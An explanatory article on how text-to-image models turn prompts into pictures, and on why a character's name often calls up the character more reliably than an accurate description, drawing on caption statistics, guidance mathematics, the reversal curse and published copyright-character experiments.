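# Names and descriptions in text-to-image prompts: why a name can call up an image that a description does not

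## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from written text, called the prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image. These models can draw many specific characters, people, species and art styles, but a model may draw a character when the prompt names it and fail to when the prompt accurately describes its appearance instead.

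He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the prompts "Mario" and "videogame, plumber" both produce Nintendo's Mario. But they also found that changing one letter of a character's name usually keeps the character from appearing in the image.

A *concept* is something a model can draw recognisably in many different pictures, such as a character, a person's face, a species or a style. A *name* is a word or phrase that conventionally refers to one concept. A *description* states visible properties of the concept without naming it, such as "a stout man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls" for Mario. A *keyword* is a single word associated with the concept, whether or not it describes how the concept looks. "Moustache" and "videogame" are both keywords for Mario, though only the first describes his appearance.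 A *trigger word* reliably calls up a concept because training linked the two, whatever the word means in ordinary language.

Names and trigger words only partly overlap, because people decide what counts as a name, while a word becomes a trigger word through a model's training. "Mario" is both. *TextTIGER* (Ozaki, Jinnno and colleagues, 2025) uses "Giant's Castle", a mountain in South Africa, as an example of a name that an image model may fail to interpret. The ordinary words in the name suggest a building.

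### From words to tokens

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) divides a text-to-image model into two components. A text encoder turns the prompt, such as "Mario riding a bicycle", into embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the text. A diffusion model then uses the embeddings to guide how it turns random noise into a picture.

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, before the encoder receives it. CLIP, the text encoder in the early versions of Stable Diffusion, uses byte pair encoding with a vocabulary of 49,152 pieces, according to Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The procedure for building the vocabulary starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair as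 a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single pieces, while a rare name comes out as several fragments. For example, an invented name like "Velmorik" might become "vel", "mor" and "ik".

Each piece has a number, which selects a starting vector from a table. The model does not use the spelling after that, so a one-letter slip can replace a familiar piece with an unrelated one, or with several fragments that rarely appeared side by side in the training captions. This is probably part of why misspelled names fail. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) provides related evidence by showing that text encoders that receive individual letters do far better on spelling tests than those that do not. A model could still learn a common misspelling from web captions, as it learns any other word.

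CLIP also converts all text to lower case, so capital letters cannot mark a word as a name. The name "Rose" and the flower "rose" start out as the same token, and only the surrounding words can distinguish them.

### What the text encoder adds

The encoder is usually a transformer, a stack of layers in which each token's vector takes in information from the vectors for other tokens. This lets the encoder combine the fragments of a name. In CLIP, a token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so in "Velmorik" the vector for the last fragment, "ik", is the first that can reflect the whole name. Whether it does depends on how often those fragments appeared together in the training data.

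The text encoder outputs a sequence of embeddings, one for each token. Some image models also use a single pooled embedding of the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 uses both because the pooled embedding keeps only coarse information about the text (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*).

Text encoders differ most in their training data. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Given a batch of *N* images and *N* texts, the training raised the similarity between the embeddings of the *N* true pairs and lowered it for the *N*² − *N* false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so anything in a caption that distinguishes its image from tens of thousands of others helps with the matching, and a name often does this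 very well. The data also favored names, because Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, which included the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume.

T5 is a language model trained only on text. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, used its largest version, T5-XXL, to encode prompts for Google's image model Imagen and left its weights unchanged. On a set of difficult, compositional prompts, human raters preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL to those made with a CLIP encoder, although the two encoders did about equally well on simpler benchmarks. Because T5 was not trained on images, if its embedding of "Mario" leads to the right face, the image model must have learned that connection from its own captioned pictures.

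Many designers combine CLIP and T5 text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, has two CLIP encoders and T5. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes CLIP embeddings as good at high-level visual concepts and styles but poor at complex spatial composition, and T5 as making up for that weakness.

Newer image models often take their embeddings from a large language model, or from a vision-language model, which has learned from images as well as text. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) cites Qwen-Image, which uses the Qwen model, as an example. *Lens* (2026) presents an image model that uses text features from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters. The best choice of encoder is far from settled. *i1* (2026) compared encoders under the same set-up and found that T5Gemma, a newer relative of T5 with the same two-part structure,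 beat both the CLIP-style encoders and the more usual kind of language model. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) argues that the image model itself works out much of how the words in a prompt combine, but this leaves open which component stores the link between a name and a face.

The encoders also accept different amounts of text. Ozaki and colleagues give these limits:

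| Text encoder | What it learned from | Usual limit | Image models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Web images matched with their captions | 77 tokens | Dreamlike 2.0; with T5, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| T5 | Text only | 512 tokens | PixArt-α; with CLIP, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Large language or vision-language model | Large bodies of text, in some cases with images | 4,096 tokens in Qwen-Image | Qwen-Image |

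A particular model may apply a lower limit. Esser et al., for instance, gave T5 only 77 tokens. These limits matter when comparing names with descriptions, because a name needs only a few tokens while a thorough description can exceed CLIP's limit. He et al. kept their descriptions to about 60 words for this reason.

Some systems change the prompt before it reaches the encoder. DALL·E 3 rewrites it, and Lens has a separate language module that expands vague requests into detailed ones. This step may add a name the user never typed or remove one they did.

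### From embeddings to a picture

In the original Stable Diffusion design, the embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, give the formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes a query vector (a row of *Q*) for each location in the unfinished image, and a key and a value (rows of *K* and *V*) for each token of the prompt. It scores each query against every key. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax then turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives a mixture of the values in those proportions. A location where a face is forming might give most of its weight to "Mario",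 and one lower down to "bicycle".

The text influences the picture only through these keys and values, so a name and a description of the same character will give the same picture only if their embeddings affect the network in the same way. Nothing in the formula ensures that they do. Stable Diffusion 3 replaces cross-attention with joint attention, in which text and image tokens exchange information in both directions, but the words still act through their embeddings.

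Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which starts as random numbers, called noise. At each step the network estimates the noise in the latent, and the sampler removes some of it. After a few dozen steps, a decoder converts the result into pixels. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 30 steps and mapped where single tokens affected the image during the process. When the prompt described a woman with glasses, the token "glasses" was already acting on the region of her head within the first four steps.

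To train such a network, developers add a known amount of noise *ε* to the latent of a captioned image and penalise the error in the network's estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here *z*<sub>t</sub> is the noisy latent at step *t*, *y* is the caption and *τ*(*y*) is its encoding. (Stable Diffusion 3 instead predicts a direction from noise to image, but this doesn't matter here.) The objective is the same for captions that name a thing and captions that describe it. The network learns whatever patterns linking wording to pictures reduce the error.

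### Guidance and negative prompts

Left to this procedure alone, a model follows its prompt rather loosely. Nearly all systems of this type strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the condition (here, the caption) at random in a share of cases, 10% being a typical figure, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. During sampling the network makes both estimates at every step and combines them:

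$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z,c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z,\varnothing)$$

In this formula *c* is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt and *w* is the guidance strength. The right-hand side equals *ε*(*z*,*c*) + *w*[*ε*(*z*,*c*) − *ε*(*z*,∅)], so guidance starts from the estimate made with the prompt and moves it further in the direction in which the prompt changed it. If one entry of the estimate is 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a strength of 2 moves it to 0.9. Saharia and colleagues write the same rule with a weight equal to *w* + 1, so a weight of 1 means no guidance. Software settings often follow that convention.

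Roughly speaking, guidance favours images from which one could guess the prompt. Ho and Salimans motivate the formula with an implicit classifier,

$$p(c\mid z) \propto \frac{p(z\mid c)}{p(z)},$$

which scores an image by how much more probable it is with the prompt than without. They add that a real network's estimates need not correspond to any actual classifier, so this is a guide to intuition more than an exact account. The price is variety. Stronger guidance gives pictures that are more typical of the prompt and more alike, and Saharia and colleagues found that very high weights also produce oversaturated, unnatural colours.

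A negative prompt enters through the same formula. It takes the place of the empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c_{+}) - w\,\epsilon(z,c_{-})$$

Sampling now moves towards what the ordinary prompt *c*<sub>+</sub> would produce and away from what the negative prompt *c*<sub>−</sub> would. When *w* is zero, the negative prompt has no effect. The negative prompt passes through the same text encoder as any other prompt, so a name in it can only push away a concept that the model connects with that name. It also takes effect late. In the example of the woman, Ban and colleagues found that the negative prompt "glasses" did not act on the right part of the image until the eighth step, because a face had to form first.

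### Where the captions come from

All of this depends on which words accompanied which pictures in training. *What the DAAM* (2022) puts the training set of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 5 billion image–caption pairs. Most of the captions are alt text, the text attached to an image on a web page, which people write for shoppers, search engines and readers who cannot see the picture. Esser and colleagues note that alt text tends to focus on the subject and leave out the background and composition.

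Recaptioning replaces or supplements alt text with captions that another model writes from the image. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues built a captioning model for DALL·E 3 because they suspected that noisy and inaccurate captions caused image models to ignore parts of detailed prompts. The alt text for a shop's photograph of a toy might name the character, as in "Super Mario figure 10 cm", while a captioning model might only describe it, as in "a small plastic figure of a man with a moustache, wearing a red cap and blue overalls, on a white background". A captioning model could supply both the name and the description, but only if it recognised the character. Esser and colleagues kept the original captions for half of their training data because they were concerned that their model would otherwise forget concepts that the captioning model did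 not recognise.

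## What probability theory predicts about names and descriptions

Training on captioned pictures teaches a model which pictures tend to go with which words. A prompt should therefore produce a character if its words were common in captions of that character and rare in other captions. How accurately the words describe the character matters much less. "A man with a moustache" is true of Mario, but also of millions of other men, and the phrase rarely appears in captions of Mario.

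### Why web captions tend to name things

People who write text to go beside a picture have little reason to say what the reader can already see. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes descriptions, which replace an image for someone who cannot see it, from captions, which appear next to an image and add information. In machine learning, "caption" usually covers both. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of bananas on Wikipedia, the alt text mentions a grocery store and several bunches of bananas, while the text below the image gives the variety, Cavendish, and its place in world trade.

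Kreiss and colleagues compared the printed captions and descriptions of 96,918 Wikipedia images. The captions contained significantly more proper nouns, and the descriptions contained more adjectives. The most frequent word pairs included "white shirt" and "dark hair" in the descriptions and "San Francisco" in the captions. Descriptions were also scarce. In a sample of 10,000 articles, about 91% of the images had a printed caption and only 6% had alt text, which in some cases was just the words "alt text".

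Named entities, such as particular people, places and organisations, make up around 34% of the words in Wikipedia captions, according to *Show, Interpret and Tell* (2022). *Transform and Tell* (2020) found at least one named entity in 97% of the captions in a large collection from *The New York Times*, and a person's name in 68%. A caption containing named entities may include nothing visual, as in this example from *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022): "Michelle LaVaughn Robinson Obama, born 1964, Chicago, Illinois."

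Encyclopedias and newspapers write about notable subjects, so these figures probably overstate how often names appear on the web at large. Image models also learn mostly from alt text, which often doesn't describe the picture. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes a dataset built from the alt text of billions of web pages. One filter, which removed hashtags and search-engine keywords among other things, kept only 3% of the candidates. Even among the texts that passed every filter, a large majority used proper names, brands, dates or quotes. Google then replaced the names with general words, so a caption about Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet became "actor on the red carpet". A model trained only on these rewritten captions could not learn to connect her name with her face.

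*Multimodal datasets* (2021) adds that most alt text is sparse and poorly written, and that some websites use it to climb search rankings. This practice probably favours names too, since people search for them. The captions in Google's finished dataset are also short, averaging about ten tokens, which leaves room for a name but not for a thorough description.

CLIP seems to have no general bias towards captions or descriptions. In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) had it score the caption and the description of each Concadia image, and the description scored higher 49.4% of the time. They tested matching text to images, and generating images might differ. But the result suggests that when a name works and a description fails, the reason is how people captioned that particular concept.

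Recaptioning shifts the balance towards description. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls recaptioning standard practice for image models. Its released captions average 164 to 189 words, depending on the source of the images. Its audit counts eight kinds of visual claim, such as objects, attributes and lighting, but has no separate category for the identity of a person or character.

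Some developers deliberately keep names in their captions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a captioning model that receives an image's web text along with the pixels, so that its captions retain names and specific entities. *Lens* instructs its captioning model to include well-known landmarks, celebrities and characters instead of giving only a "common description". *Z-Image* (2025) calls such knowledge critical for drawing named entities accurately. These teams evidently expect that a model will not learn a name from descriptions alone.

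### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains 600 images of an invented character, a stout man with a moustache and a red cap, and 30,000 rival images, which show other things that the same words might suggest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model has learned the proportions in its data exactly and that every picture it draws shows either the character or a rival.

Before anyone types a prompt, the odds for the character are 600 to 30,000, or 0.02. Bayes' rule gives the odds once the prompt is known:

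$$\frac{P(\text{character}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{words})}=\frac{P(\text{character})}{P(\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{character})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{rival})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more common the words are in the character's captions than in the rivals'. Suppose the name appears in 540 of the character's captions (90%) and 60 of the rivals' (0.2%), perhaps because some real people have the same name. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 0.2, or 450. Multiplying by 0.02 gives odds of 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

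| Words in the prompt | Character captions (of 600) | Rival captions (of 30,000) | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the character | Probability | Odds with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 540 | 60 | 450 | 9 | 90% | About 1.8 million |
| An accurate description | 12 | 3,000 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.4% | 0.00016 |
| Two odd keywords | 12 | 3 | 200 | 4 | 80% | 160,000 |

The description and the keywords each appear in 12 character captions. The probability is 0.4% for the description and 80% for the keywords entirely because 3,000 of the rivals' captions contain the description and only three contain the keywords. The description is true of all 600 character images, but this doesn't affect the probability. Even if all 600 captions included the description, its probability would rise only to 600 in 3,600, or 17%.

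Classifier-free guidance exaggerates these differences. In theory it aims at the distribution

$$\tilde{p}(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where *x* is an image, *c* is the prompt and *γ* is the guidance weight, equal to *w* + 1 in Ho and Salimans's notation. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and describes guidance as reweighting images by a likelihood ratio. For the invented character, this means raising the likelihood ratio to the power *γ* before multiplying by the starting odds of 0.02. With *γ* = 3, the name's ratio of 450 becomes about 91 million, and the odds rise from 9 to about 1.8 million. The keywords go from 4 to 160,000. The description's ratio is below one, so cubing it makes it smaller, and the odds fall from 0.004 to 0.00016.

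Guidance also makes words that are only moderately exclusive to the character more effective. Without it, a wording must be more than 50 times as common in the character's captions as in the rivals' to make the character the more likely result. With *γ* = 3, it must be only about 3.7 times as common, which is the cube root of 50.

Recaptioning could push a description past that threshold. If a captioning model gave the description to all 600 images of the character and to 6,000 rival images that also fit it, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and the probability of the character would be 9% without guidance and 71% with it. This may explain how a few ordinary words can produce a character that the prompt doesn't name.

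Real guidance only approximates this calculation. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that neither DDPM nor DDIM, two common sampling methods, produces the distribution in the formula. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains why. Guidance applies the formula to noisy distributions at each step, and adding noise to two distributions before combining them gives a different result from combining them first.

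The huge odds are especially doubtful. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows mathematically that when a prompt fits several kinds of image, some starting noise leads to the less common kinds however strong the guidance is. If trained networks behave the same way, those kinds would appear far more often than once in 1.8 million pictures. The probability calculation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

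### The reversal curse

The argument so far covers only direct links between words and pictures, but a description might also work indirectly, through the name. The text encoder could turn "the plumber from Nintendo's best-known games" into an embedding close to that of "Mario", and the model would then generate the right picture. Research on language models gives some reason to doubt that this happens reliably.

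Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". They made up facts about fictitious people, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". For one set of 30 facts, the name came first in every training sentence, and for another set the description came first. They then trained the largest version of GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact and asked about the facts in both directions:

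| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

After name-first training, the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Including other facts in both orders didn't help, nor did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000.

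Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt itself contains "A is B", so the difficulty is in recalling the fact.

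A later study, *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024), trained six smaller models on the same kind of name-first sentences. Given a description, the models recalled the right name only 0.3% to 3.9% of the time, but they picked it out of four options 65% to 78% of the time. So they had learned something usable in both directions. Models trained on description-first sentences did little better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. When asked to write down the relevant fact before answering, models usually began it with a name, even if the question had given a description.

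Language models can partly overcome the reversal curse with different training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced it by training models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact. They attribute its persistence in models trained on trillions of tokens to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to account for most mentions while most items are rare, so that a rare fact may never appear in both orders. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that seem to add no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversed questions from almost zero to about 50%, without any reversed facts in its training data.

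Models that learn by filling in blanks do better, but only if the training sometimes blanks out the names. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained such a model on invented celebrities, and it answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly. When the training never blanked out the names, it answered none correctly. Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately.

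Only part of this carries over to text-to-image models. Captions can link a description to a picture directly, so an image model does not have to produce the name. The curse applies only when the model has to get from the description to the picture through the name. Its effect also depends on how the text encoder was trained. Berglund's models learned to predict the next word, as many of the newer language-model encoders did, but CLIP learned to match texts with images and T5 learned by filling in blanks. The web probably contains the important facts about a character as famous as Mario in every order, so the curse should matter most for obscure concepts.

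Many descriptions also don't identify one particular person or thing, whereas each of Berglund's descriptions fitted exactly one invented person. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always produce a valid reverse. For example, Mario is only one of many men with moustaches, so a model asked for "a man with a moustache" is not wrong to draw someone else.

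A model's ability to get from one thing to another depends on the direction in which its training data linked them, and this more general finding does carry over. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar cause for why some models can draw images that they cannot describe in words.

### Testable predictions

If exclusive association matters more than accuracy, several things should follow:

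1. Misspelt names should fail, unless the misspelling is itself common in captions of the concept.
2. Common names should beat rare ones. A name that appears in only five captions may be perfectly exclusive, but five examples give a network little chance to learn it. Of two equally common names, the one that fewer other things share should work better.
3. Keywords should work if they often share captions with the name, whether or not they describe anything visible. Accurate words that seldom appear in captions of the concept should do little.
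4. Descriptions should win when the model does not know the name. *Z-Image* gives the example of "Squirrel Fish", a Chinese dish. A model that has not learned the dish may combine a squirrel with a fish, whereas a plain description of the food would at least avoid the squirrel.

The prediction about keywords is the best test, because a model that responded mainly to accuracy would do better with a careful description than with two odd words. He and colleagues found some support for this prediction, since the keywords that worked best in their experiments were those that most often appeared in captions with the character's name in LAION, a large public collection of web images and alt text.

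### What the argument leaves out

The largest omission is generalisation to unseen combinations. A thorough description is usually a string of words that nobody has written before, so it appears in no captions and there are no occurrences to count. Yet image models routinely handle new combinations. Oh and colleagues give the example of an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, which a model can put together from an astronaut, a horse and a Mars-like landscape if its captions covered each of them.

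The same ability can make a description work. Suppose a description of the invented character has five parts, each three times as common in the character's captions as in the rivals'. If the parts were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to 243, and the probability of the character would be 83% even without guidance. In practice the parts are not independent, since people who wear overalls are also more likely to wear caps, so the true probability would be lower. But detail can make up for some of a description's lack of exclusivity. In tests of 50 famous characters with the image model Playground v2.5, He and colleagues found that descriptions of about 60 words produced around 48% of the characters, compared with around 60% for names. That gap is far smaller than the one in the worked example, which treats the description as a single unit.

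A model can also combine parts into a close likeness of a character it never learned. If a prompt specifies a moustache, a cap and overalls, the model can draw all three without having seen a picture of Mario.

The calculation's other simplifications matter less. It treats every wording separately, but an encoder may give "mustache" and "moustache" similar embeddings, so that what the model learns from captions with one spelling also applies to the other. It also assumes that the network has learned every proportion exactly, which is unlikely for words that appear in only a dozen captions. And it counts every picture as either the character or a rival, although a model can also draw something in between, such as a man with Mario's cap and someone else's face.

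## Experiments that compare names, keywords and descriptions as prompts

A simple way to test these predictions is to ask one model for the same character in different words and count how often the character appears. CopyCat, a test of 50 famous characters released by He and colleagues, did this. The results suggest that, for characters this famous, a name produces the character only modestly more often than a careful description does, and almost no more often than a long list of keywords.

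### Fifty famous characters

The characters belong to 18 American and international studios and subsidiaries, and include Batman, Elsa, Pikachu and Monkey D. Luffy. He and colleagues chose popular characters because they were more likely to be in the models' training data. They tested four open image models (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF), the video model VideoFusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, but ran most of their comparisons on Playground v2.5.

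The language model GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and was told to say how each character looks in around 60 words without using the name. It also listed 50 candidate keywords per character, which could describe the character's appearance or just be closely related to the character.

He and colleagues ranked these candidates in several ways. One was to run the name *C* and each keyword *w* through the image model's own text encoder *g* and calculate the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

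$$s(w)=\frac{g(C)\cdot g(w)}{\lVert g(C)\rVert\,\lVert g(w)\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers also counted how many texts contained both the keyword and the name, separately for the captions in LAION-2B, a large part of the LAION collection, and for three collections of plain text. As a baseline, they took the keywords that a language model listed first.

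The researchers asked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, whether each image contained any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. On a sample of 200 images, its answers matched the majority view of six of the researchers 82.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. When the question named the character, accuracy fell to 69%, perhaps because the name suggested the answer.

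| Prompt given to Playground v2.5 | Characters produced, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Name | 30.3 |
| Description of about 60 words | 24 in the main text, 21.0 in the appendix |
| Five keywords that most often shared LAION captions with the name | 19.7 |
| 10 "curated" keywords | 14.0 |
| 20 "curated" keywords | 28.0 |
| 50 "curated" keywords | 29.7 |
| Name with one letter replaced at random | 8 |
| Name with three letters replaced at random | 1 |

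The figures with decimals are averages over repeated runs. Even the name failed for about 20 of the 50 characters. The other open models had similar results with names, from 24.7 characters for PixArt-α to 33.7 for DeepFloyd IF.

How well a description works depends heavily on its wording. He and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the name's. The closest descriptions produced 24 characters (26 according to the appendix) and the most distant only 16. That difference is about as large as the one between names and descriptions. It may also explain why the paper gives two figures for descriptions, since the 24 in the main text matches the result for the closest ones.

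The name's lead of 13 to 19 percentage points is imprecise because the test covered only 50 characters. The margin of error would be about 19 points if the two sets of results were independent samples, but it is probably smaller because both prompts covered the same characters.

Five keywords chosen by their co-occurrence in LAION produced more characters than ten "curated" ones, so the choice of words mattered more than their number. Keywords from LAION captions also mostly worked better than those from the plain-text collections, which fits the theory's prediction about keywords.

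But these results don't establish the cause. He and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered captions, and the words that often share captions with a name may also be the most informative descriptions. Their count also measures how often "red" appears in captions of Mario but not how often it appears in other captions, so it leaves out half of the likelihood ratio. A ranking that used both might have done better.

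### Misspelled names and failed descriptions

Names are much more fragile than descriptions. Replacing a single letter in a name at random cut the number of characters generated from about 30 to 8, while adding an irrelevant word such as "dancing" or "swimming" made little difference. But random replacements are harsher than ordinary typing errors, and He and colleagues did not separately test misspellings common on the web.

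A description that fails to produce Mickey Mouse will usually still produce a cartoon mouse, whereas a badly misspelled name may not. He and colleagues scored each image by the probability that a vision-language model would answer yes when asked whether it showed the right general kind of character. The scores averaged about 0.74 for correct names and 0.78 for descriptions, but only 0.33 for names with three wrong letters.

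### How much the gap varies

Results differed widely among the 50 characters, which the average does not show. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, tested only six characters (Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Super Mario, Batman and Superman) but made many more images of each. For each character and open image model, they generated 100 images from the name and 100 more from descriptions, one from each of 100 descriptions written by GPT-4. For closed models they made 20 of each. Five people then judged whether each image was similar to the intended character.

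| Model | Name, average | Description, average | Lowest result for a description | Highest result for a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98% | 32% | Iron Man, 7% | Spider-Man, 57% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 54% | Mario, 10% | Superman, 94% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 100% | 62% | Mario, 6% | Superman, 94% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 100% | 73% | Iron Man, 30% | Superman, 89% |
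| DALL·E 3 in Microsoft Designer | 100% | 73% | Batman, 43% | Spider-Man, 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 93% | Batman, 86% | Spider-Man, 100% |

The averages are simple means of the results for the six characters, rounded to whole numbers.

Mario in Stable Diffusion XL is the clearest example of a name succeeding where a description fails. The model drew him every time from his name, so it had learned what he looks like, but it drew him only 10% of the time from a description. Yet descriptions of Superman worked 94% of the time in the same model, and descriptions of Mario worked 83% of the time in Kandinsky and 95% of the time in Midjourney. The advantage of names over descriptions therefore varies by character and model, even among very famous characters.

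Some of the variation between models may come from the prompts. Wang and colleagues limited descriptions for Stable Diffusion models to 50 tokens to fit the text encoder, and their examples for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney are much longer. Those examples also include useful clues unrelated to the character's face or clothes. The one for Mario calls him a plumber and puts mushroom-shaped houses behind him. DALL·E 3 also rewrites prompts, which may have affected its results.

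The scores are also much higher than in CopyCat. When prompted by name, Stable Diffusion XL produced 33 of He and colleagues' 50 characters (66%), compared with 100% for Wang and colleagues' six. Those six are among the most famous characters in the world, and it is easier for an image to count as "similar to Batman" than to be recognised by a judge who does not know which character to expect.

### Fourteen models in 2026

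The newest direct comparison, Sony AI's report *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), found a wider gap. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 image models, including GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana, Runway's Gen-4 Image and FLUX.1-dev. Their 201 subjects were celebrities, cartoon and manga characters, superheroes and villains, video game characters and company logos.

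Prompts with a name gave recognisable results about 50% of the time, averaged over all the models. Prompts without the name did so 27% to 28% of the time, whether they were 30-word descriptions, 60-word descriptions or lists of up to 50 keywords. Adding a description after the name did not improve the results.

Refusals make the name's advantage look smaller than it is, because Hoag and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure to produce a recognisable image. Many commercial services decline to draw certain characters or people, and they refuse more often when the prompt contains the name. Amazon's two models and Runway's refused about 80% of the name prompts, while on average the models refused 7% to 8% of the prompts without names. Models that seldom refused names had a much larger gap between names and descriptions.

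Other parts of the design favoured names. A name prompt also included the subject's category and origin, as in "A depiction of Wonder Woman (comic superhero/villain - DC Comics)." The descriptions came from Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, and contained mistakes. One gave Wonder Woman "long, flowing golden hair", although the model's own list of keywords for her correctly included long black hair. Better descriptions might have narrowed the gap. The gap is wider than in CopyCat, but it is hard to tell whether this is because of the newer image models, the less famous subjects or the poorer descriptions.

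The results also depended on how easy the subject was to describe. Hoag and colleagues show a sample of 56 attempts for each of three subjects, using 14 models and four kinds of prompt, two of which included the name. Their judge found recognisable content in 40 of the attempts for Wonder Woman, 34 for the Apple logo and 19 for the actor Daniel Craig. Only 28 attempts per subject used the name, so at least 12 of the recognisable images for Wonder Woman came from descriptions or keywords.

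Craig's description, which mentioned a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, would fit many men. Hoag and colleagues suggest that such generic descriptions may partly explain why celebrities had the lowest success rate of any category. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their models to avoid drawing them.

The models also produced recognisable images of the more popular subjects 1.7 times as often as of the less popular ones. But Llama 3.1-8B chose the subjects, so even the less popular ones were well known enough for a small language model to list. None of these comparisons includes a truly obscure character, whose name might be the only wording that works or might be a word the model never learned.

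### Errors in judging a likeness

Judging the images automatically adds another uncertainty. Hoag and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which was right about 68% of the time on 14,809 images that people had labelled. Answering "no" for every image would have been right 54% of the time. The model also checked for any recognisable character, celebrity or logo, so a description of one superhero could count as a success if it produced a different one.

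In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 images for each of five famous characters. Some showed the character, and others showed a look-alike that human judges did not accept as a match. The vision-language models they tested recognised nearly all the real characters but also accepted many of the look-alikes. When GPT-4o was given no examples, it recognised every real image of Batman, but only 37% of the images it accepted showed Batman.

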